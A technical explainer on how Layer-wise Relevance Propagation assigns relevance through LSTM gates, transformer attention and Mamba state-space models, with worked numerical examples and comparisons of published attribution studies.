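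One comparison seems to contradict the good results for LRP. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) tested LRP, DeepLIFT, Occlusion and two gradient-based methods on several networks, including an LSTM with 64 units that classified 87.3% of IMDB film reviews correctly.

Ancona and colleagues' test, Sensitivity-n, removes a random set of $n$ features, such as words or pixels, and compares the drop in the score with the sum of those features' relevances. They measured the correlation between the two quantities over 100 random sets per input and 1,000 inputs per dataset. DeepLIFT failed on the LSTM, and LRP failed on networks with sigmoid functions, which LSTM gates use. Poerner and colleagues describe a graph from an earlier paper by Ancona's group, which shows a word-deletion test on a sentiment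 LSTM. Occlusion, Gradient × Input and integrated gradients tied for first in that test, and LRP and DeepLIFT did worse.

The disagreement comes from the gates. Ancona and colleagues prove that the epsilon rule is equivalent to Gradient × Input if we replace the slope of every activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. This makes LRP easy to program, but the proof covers only networks that don't multiply neurons together, which excludes LSTMs. They applied the method to the LSTM anyway, using ordinary derivatives at the gate products, and this has two harmful effects.

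The first problem is the double counting that Arras and colleagues object to. The second arises inside the gate. If the gate's weighted sum is 0.01, its value is about 0.50, and the ratio of output to input is about 50. Suppose the gate multiplies a signal of −0.8, giving a product of −0.40. An input that contributed 0.5 to the gate's sum then receives a relevance of about −20, fifty times the relevance of the product. Ancona and colleagues suspect that LRP fails with sigmoid functions because of this ratio, which only the stabiliser limits.

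Poerner and colleagues took the poor results as a sign that LRP does not work well on LSTMs if the gates take part in the backward pass, so they treated the gates as weights. The contrast is clearest for DeepLIFT, which failed on the IMDB LSTM with ordinary derivatives at the gates but scored 78% to 94% on the three LSTM tests in the table above with gates as weights. The change in gate treatment is the most plausible explanation, but this is not a controlled comparison because the two studies used different data and measures.

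Ancona and colleagues also concede that LRP can work on LSTMs with an adjusted rule for products, and cite the Copenhagen paper. They object that the adjusted rule no longer fits their formulation of LRP as a modified gradient and needs custom code. But LRP-all does fit, because a program can treat the gates as constants when it computes the gradient.

Their result is therefore evidence against sending relevance through the gates with ordinary derivatives, but not against LRP-all. None of the three groups reports a Sensitivity-n test with constant gates, so we don't know whether LRP would have matched Occlusion and the gradient-based methods on the IMDB reviews.

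## When should the gates receive relevance?

LRP-all performed best in both the deletion and the arithmetic tests, but it leaves out one kind of influence. A word can change the score by opening or closing a gate for another word, without writing anything into memory itself. LRP-all sends no relevance into gates, so such a word receives none.

In a constructed example, a player earns a point for every coin collected after picking up a moneybag. One memory cell counts coins by adding 1 times its input gate for each coin. A second cell outputs 0 before the player has the moneybag and 1 afterwards. The counter's sigmoid input gate multiplies that output by 8 and adds a bias of −4, so the gate is 0.018 before the moneybag and 0.982 after it. If the player finds a coin, then the moneybag, then two more coins, the count ends at 1.982.

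| Event | LRP-all | LRP-half | Fall in the count without this event |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coin | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Moneybag | 0 | 1.964 | 1.928 |
| Second coin | 0.982 | 0.491 | 0.982 |
| Third coin | 0.982 | 0.491 | 0.982 |
| Bias of the gate | 0 | −0.973 | |

Both columns of relevance add up to 1.982. LRP-all gives the moneybag no relevance, although the player would have scored almost nothing without it. LRP-half assigns half of each coin's relevance to the gate. At the last two coins, the gate's weighted sum is 8 − 4 = 4, so the plain rule gives the moneybag twice the gate's relevance and assigns the difference to the bias. The close match with the last column is partly luck, because a weight of 6 and a bias of −2 would leave the gate just as open for those coins but give the moneybag 1.473.

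### The Moneybag experiment

The example simplifies an experiment in the 2019 chapter by Arras and colleagues. An agent moves left or right along a line, where it can collect a Moneybag and Coins. Only Coins collected after the Moneybag count toward the reward, which the agent gets all at once at the end. The researchers trained an LSTM to predict that reward from the sequence of events and moves, then used LRP to divide the prediction among the steps.

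LRP-all gave relevance to the Coins and none to the Moneybag. The LSTM had stored the Moneybag event and used it to open the input gate of a coin counter, much as in the example above. LRP-prop and LRP-half gave relevance to the Moneybag and to the moves that led to it, but they lost a small amount of relevance, which got stuck in the cell, mainly at the input gate of the first step.

This is limited evidence for sharing relevance with the gates. The chapter shows relevances for individual sequences from one kind of network and gives no score over many games. The researchers also did not test whether an agent learns better from the rewards that one rule or another produces.

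The other evidence against LRP-all supports the same conclusion. In one of Hao's hand-built networks, LRP-all gave no relevance to a letter whose only role was to let a later letter increase a counter. Arras and colleagues also report that LRP-all does worse on their arithmetic tasks when the LSTM has more memory cells, though they give no figures. They suspect that larger LSTMs use the gates to store the numbers.

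The gate and the signal can swap roles. For example, a cell input may always be 0.9 because its bias sets it, while the input gate opens wider for larger numbers. The product then varies with the number only through the gate, but LRP-all sends all the relevance to the cell input, where the bias absorbs it. Arras and colleagues note that the same thing can happen in addition if all the numbers are positive. This condition makes sense because a gate can't be negative, so it can't directly represent the signed numbers in their one-cell addition task.

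The sentiment model has 120 memory cells, more than enough to use gates in this way. LRP-all's deletion score of 97 suggests that the model seldom does so for its most influential words. The score is weaker evidence about words with a moderate influence, since the test removed at most three words per sentence.

### LSTMs built to be explained

The network in the Moneybag experiment was not a standard LSTM. Arras and colleagues had simplified it so that LRP would have less to untangle. In the notation used for the sentiment model, with constants $a$ and $a'$ that set the scale, its equations are:

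$$
\begin{aligned}
\tilde{c}_t &= a\,\sigma(U_c x_t + b_c) && \text{cell input}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
c_t &= c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t && \text{cell state}\\
h_t &= a' \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}
$$

This LSTM has no forget gate, so its memory never fades, and no output gate, so a later event can't hide an earlier one's contribution. The cell input is always positive, so contributions to the memory can't cancel. Positive inputs at every step would make the memory drift upwards, so the researchers initialize the biases of the cell input and the input gate to negative values, which keeps the activations of both small by default.

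The cell input depends only on the current event, and the input gate depends only on the previous hidden state. How a rule divides relevance between them therefore also determines how much goes to the current event and how much to earlier ones.

The chapter describes two variants of this design. One keeps an output gate that takes only the previous hidden state as input. The other has no gates and simply sums the cell inputs, so it needs no gate rule.

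These changes remove most of the reasons why sharing relevance between gate and signal fails on a standard LSTM. In a standard LSTM, LRP-prop can assign shares of 9 and −8 to a gate of 0.9 and a signal of −0.8. After the changes, the signal is positive, so both shares lie between 0 and 1. For example, a gate of 0.9 and a signal of 1.8 get one third and two thirds.

Without forget and output gates, the first word's content also passes through only one product, however long the sentence is, so LRP-half leaves it half of the relevance instead of a tiny fraction. The deep Taylor argument for LRP-all no longer applies, because it requires a signal that can reach zero.

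The gate's weighted sum can still be close to zero, because the bias is usually negative and the hidden state may make a positive contribution. The plain rule can then produce large relevances of opposite sign, as it does in a standard LSTM.

Arras and colleagues concede that the simplified LSTM may need more memory cells to solve the same problems. They tested it only on the game, so its accuracy on film reviews is unknown. A review whose opinion reverses partway through could be hard for it, because without a forget gate it can't drop what it stored about the first clause. It would have to store praise and complaints in separate cells and weigh them against each other at the end.

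### Crediting each step with the change in the prediction

Another option is to use a method that needs no gate rules. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina and colleagues consider three methods for dividing a predicted reward, including LRP, and prefer one that is simpler than LRP. The network predicts the final reward after every step, and each step receives the difference between its prediction and the previous one. They object that LRP uses information from later in the sequence, so the reward for an action can depend on what happened afterwards, which tends to give it a high variance.

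For "dull but charming", the running score is −0.48 after the first word, −0.402 after the second and 0.609 after the third. Each word's relevance is the change in score, which is −0.48 for "dull", 0.078 for "but" and 1.011 for "charming". The value for "charming" includes the 0.201 it contributed by halving an unfavourable memory, which none of the LRP gate rules credited to it.

The method works only if the prediction at each step is a forecast of the final reward. In the coin example, the count doesn't change when the player picks up the moneybag, so the moneybag would again get nothing. A forecast of the final reward would rise at that moment, so *RUDDER* requires a network trained to make this forecast at every step.

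Taking differences between successive predictions would probably mark "good" as the negative word in "not good", because the score would drop when the network reads "good". A bi-directional LSTM also has no single running prediction to take differences of, because it has two running states that move in opposite directions.

### What this implies for "not" and "but"

No published experiment seems to compare gate rules on negated phrases or on sentences with "but", so the implications for sentiment models are inferences from how the rules work.

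The Moneybag opened a gate, but a negator would more plausibly close one. Suppose an LSTM that reads from left to right writes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 into memory for "good", and that a preceding "not" only lowers the input gate for "good" from 0.9 to 0.1. Then "not good" writes 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the negator has lowered the score by 0.64.

LRP-all gives "not" a relevance of 0 and "good" 0.08. LRP-half gives 0.04 to the gate and 0.04 directly to "good". If the gate's weighted sum is −2.2, with −4.4 from "not" and 2.2 from "good", the plain rule turns the gate's share into +0.08 for "not" and −0.04 for "good". As a result, "not" appears positive and "good" appears irrelevant, because its two shares cancel. LRP-half does worse than LRP-all here because "not" works by making the gate block most of the signal, and the relevance that LRP-half divides comes only from the small part that got through.

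The same reasoning applies when "but" closes a forget gate on the first clause, because a sharing rule gives "but" relevance of the same sign as that clause. Sharing is most likely to help with a word that opens an input gate for the words that follow, as an intensifier might.

LRP-all does give some relevance to negators, which received an average of 2.5 in phrases like "not good". One could directly measure the effect that "not" has through the gates of other words by recording the gate values for a sentence without "not", then running the full sentence with those gate values at the remaining words. The difference from the normal score would be that effect, and comparing it with the relevance from each rule would show which rule comes closest.

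### Attention weights as gates

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, raise the same question. A transformer has no memory cell. It computes a new vector for each word as a weighted average of vectors from other words, called values. The weights come from comparing the word's query vector with the key vector of each of the others:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = A\,V$$

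Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a key vector. An attention weight resembles a gate because it lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies a value. In 2022 Ali and colleagues proposed holding the attention weights constant, which sends all the relevance to the values. Arras and colleagues point out in their 2025 study of transformers that this is equivalent to LRP-all.

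Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, agree that constant attention improved on earlier attempts but object that it only sidesteps the nonlinear parts of the network. Their own method splits the relevance of each product equally between the attention weight and the value, like LRP-half. It then passes the attention weight's half back through the softmax:

$$R_i = x_i \Big( R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j \Big)$$

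In this formula $x_i$ is an input of the softmax, $s_i$ the corresponding output and $R'_i$ the relevance of that output. Suppose two words have inputs 2.2 and 0, which give weights of about 0.9 and 0.1, and only the first weight has any relevance, 0.5. The rule passes on 2.2 × (0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.11 and drops the rest. Achtibat and colleagues justify this loss of relevance by comparing it to a bias. Even if all its inputs are zero, a softmax over $N$ words outputs $1/N$ for each, and no input accounts for that.

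The softmax rule is Gradient × Input applied to that one function, as Arras and colleagues note. This differs from how the LSTM comparisons handled gates. They passed a gate's relevance unchanged through $\sigma$, so the plain rule then had to divide it by the gate's weighted sum, however small. The transformer approach would suggest the following for an LSTM gate $g = \sigma(z)$:

$$R_z = z\,(1-g)\,R_g$$

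The factor $z$ cancels the later division by $z$, so a small sum causes no problems. In the "not good" example, "not" would get −4.4 × 0.9 × 0.04, or about −0.16, which has the right sign but is much smaller in magnitude than its true effect of −0.64. The credit still shrinks to zero as the gate closes, and the relevances no longer add up to the score.

None of the LSTM comparisons of gate rules included this combination. The poor results of LRP-half are therefore evidence against an equal split combined with passing relevance unchanged through $\sigma$, but only indirect evidence against sharing relevance with the gates in general.

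### Constant or shared attention: the tests

Achtibat and colleagues report that their method explained several large language models and image transformers more faithfully than the alternatives did. The 2025 study by Arras and colleagues, two of whom also helped develop AttnLRP, compares constant and shared attention on about 29,000 sentences. As before, the model must choose a singular or plural verb, so a good explanation should point to the subject. The researchers explained the difference between the two verb forms' scores, using only sentences where the model chose correctly. The table shows how often the subject was among the two most relevant tokens (words or pieces of words).

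| Model | Attention constant | Attention shared (AttnLRP) | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.080 |
| BERT large | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.241 |

Sharing relevance works better on BERT and much better on Llama, while holding attention constant works slightly better on GPT-2. The better method for each model is the same under two other measures, the rank of the subject and the share of positive relevance that falls on it. The best method on GPT-2 was ALTI-Logit, a different decomposition that also holds attention constant. Arras and colleagues can't explain why model families with such similar components differ and leave the question to future work. The two LRP variants differ in how they treat both the product and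 the softmax, so the test doesn't show which difference matters.

In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the task closest to the LSTM experiments. They trained BERT to classify reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and IMDB, and compared each explanation with leave-one-out, a form of Occlusion that hides one token at a time. On the treebank, the correlation was 0.52 for constant attention and 0.22 for shared attention. On IMDB the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

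The deletion tests in the same study are less clear. You and colleagues measured the gap between deleting the least relevant tokens first and deleting the most relevant first, where a larger gap is better. Sharing scored slightly higher on the treebank (0.83 against 0.79), and constant attention scored slightly higher on IMDB (6.75 against 6.36). Leave-one-out scored only 0.78 on the treebank and 3.14 on IMDB, so a method can agree with it without finding the words that matter together. Replacing the sharing rules in one layer at a time helped most in the middle and later layers, which suggests that the best choice can vary within a single network.

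You et al. also identify a flaw in equal splitting: the relevance each factor receives depends on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, multiplying 2 × 3 first gives the three factors relevance of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying 3 × 4 first gives them 12, 6 and 6. The researchers trained a small image classifier without a softmax and computed the same function in both orders, and the two explanations had a correlation of only 0.79.

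An LSTM's forget gates form such a chain. In "dull but charming", LRP-half leaves "dull" a quarter of its −0.216 because it halves the relevance at each of two successive forget gates. A program that multiplied the two gates together first would produce the same score, but "dull" would keep half. If the gates are treated as constants, the order makes no difference.

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) treats attention as constant in a method that covers many kinds of image transformer. The paper also reports that extending existing attention rules to some of these networks made the total relevance collapse to zero or grow several times over. The resulting maps still passed tests that check only the location of their highest point, which is a reason for caution about tests like the verb task.

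### State-space models

Mamba is a more recent kind of sequence model that reads a text step by step, and it is closer to an LSTM than a transformer is. At its core is a state-space model with a memory $h_t$:

$$h_t = A_t\, h_{t-1} + B_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\, h_t$$

The network computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from its input at each step. They determine how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new input to add and what to output, so their roles are similar to those of the forget, input and output gates. Each Mamba block then multiplies the output $y_t$ by a second vector, called a gate, which is also computed from the input.

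In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) treat the two kinds of multiplication differently. They hold $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ constant, as LRP-all would, but split relevance equally at the final gate. They tested each choice by deleting parts of the input in order of relevance, using film reviews from the binary treebank and photographs. Higher scores are better.

| Treatment | Film reviews | Photographs |
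|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Ordinary derivatives through $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ | 0.577 | 0.144 |
| Ordinary derivatives at the final gate | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Final gate held constant | 1.577 | 3.592 |

Holding the parameters inside the memory constant made by far the largest difference. This was compared with ordinary derivatives, which break conservation, so it doesn't show that constant parameters work better there than an equal split. At the final gate, the researchers compared the two, and the equal split worked better on both tasks. Holding that gate constant was even worse than using the ordinary derivative, which counts its relevance twice.

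A likely reason is that the final gate's output has no upper limit, unlike an LSTM gate's. Its activation function multiplies a number $x$ by $\sigma(x)$, so an input of 3 gives about 2.86. The gate can therefore carry content as well as control how much content passes. Giving it no relevance would then lose part of the explanation, as happens when an LSTM stores a number in a gate.

### Newer recurrent models

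Arras and colleagues (2025) suggest repeating their grammar test on xLSTM, a 2024 successor to the LSTM. There appears to be no LRP study of xLSTM. The results for ordinary LSTMs may not apply to it, since some xLSTM gates use an exponential function instead of $\sigma$ and can exceed 1. Like Mamba's final gate, these gates could carry content.

Software that applies LRP automatically makes the choice of rule harder to notice. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) defines rules for 47 basic operations instead of whole layers, so its program also runs on Mamba without special code. The program had rules for 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 different networks, but that figure doesn't measure whether they were the right rules. Nothing in a multiplication marks which factor is the gate, so a program that works at this level can't apply LRP-all unless someone specifies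 the gate.
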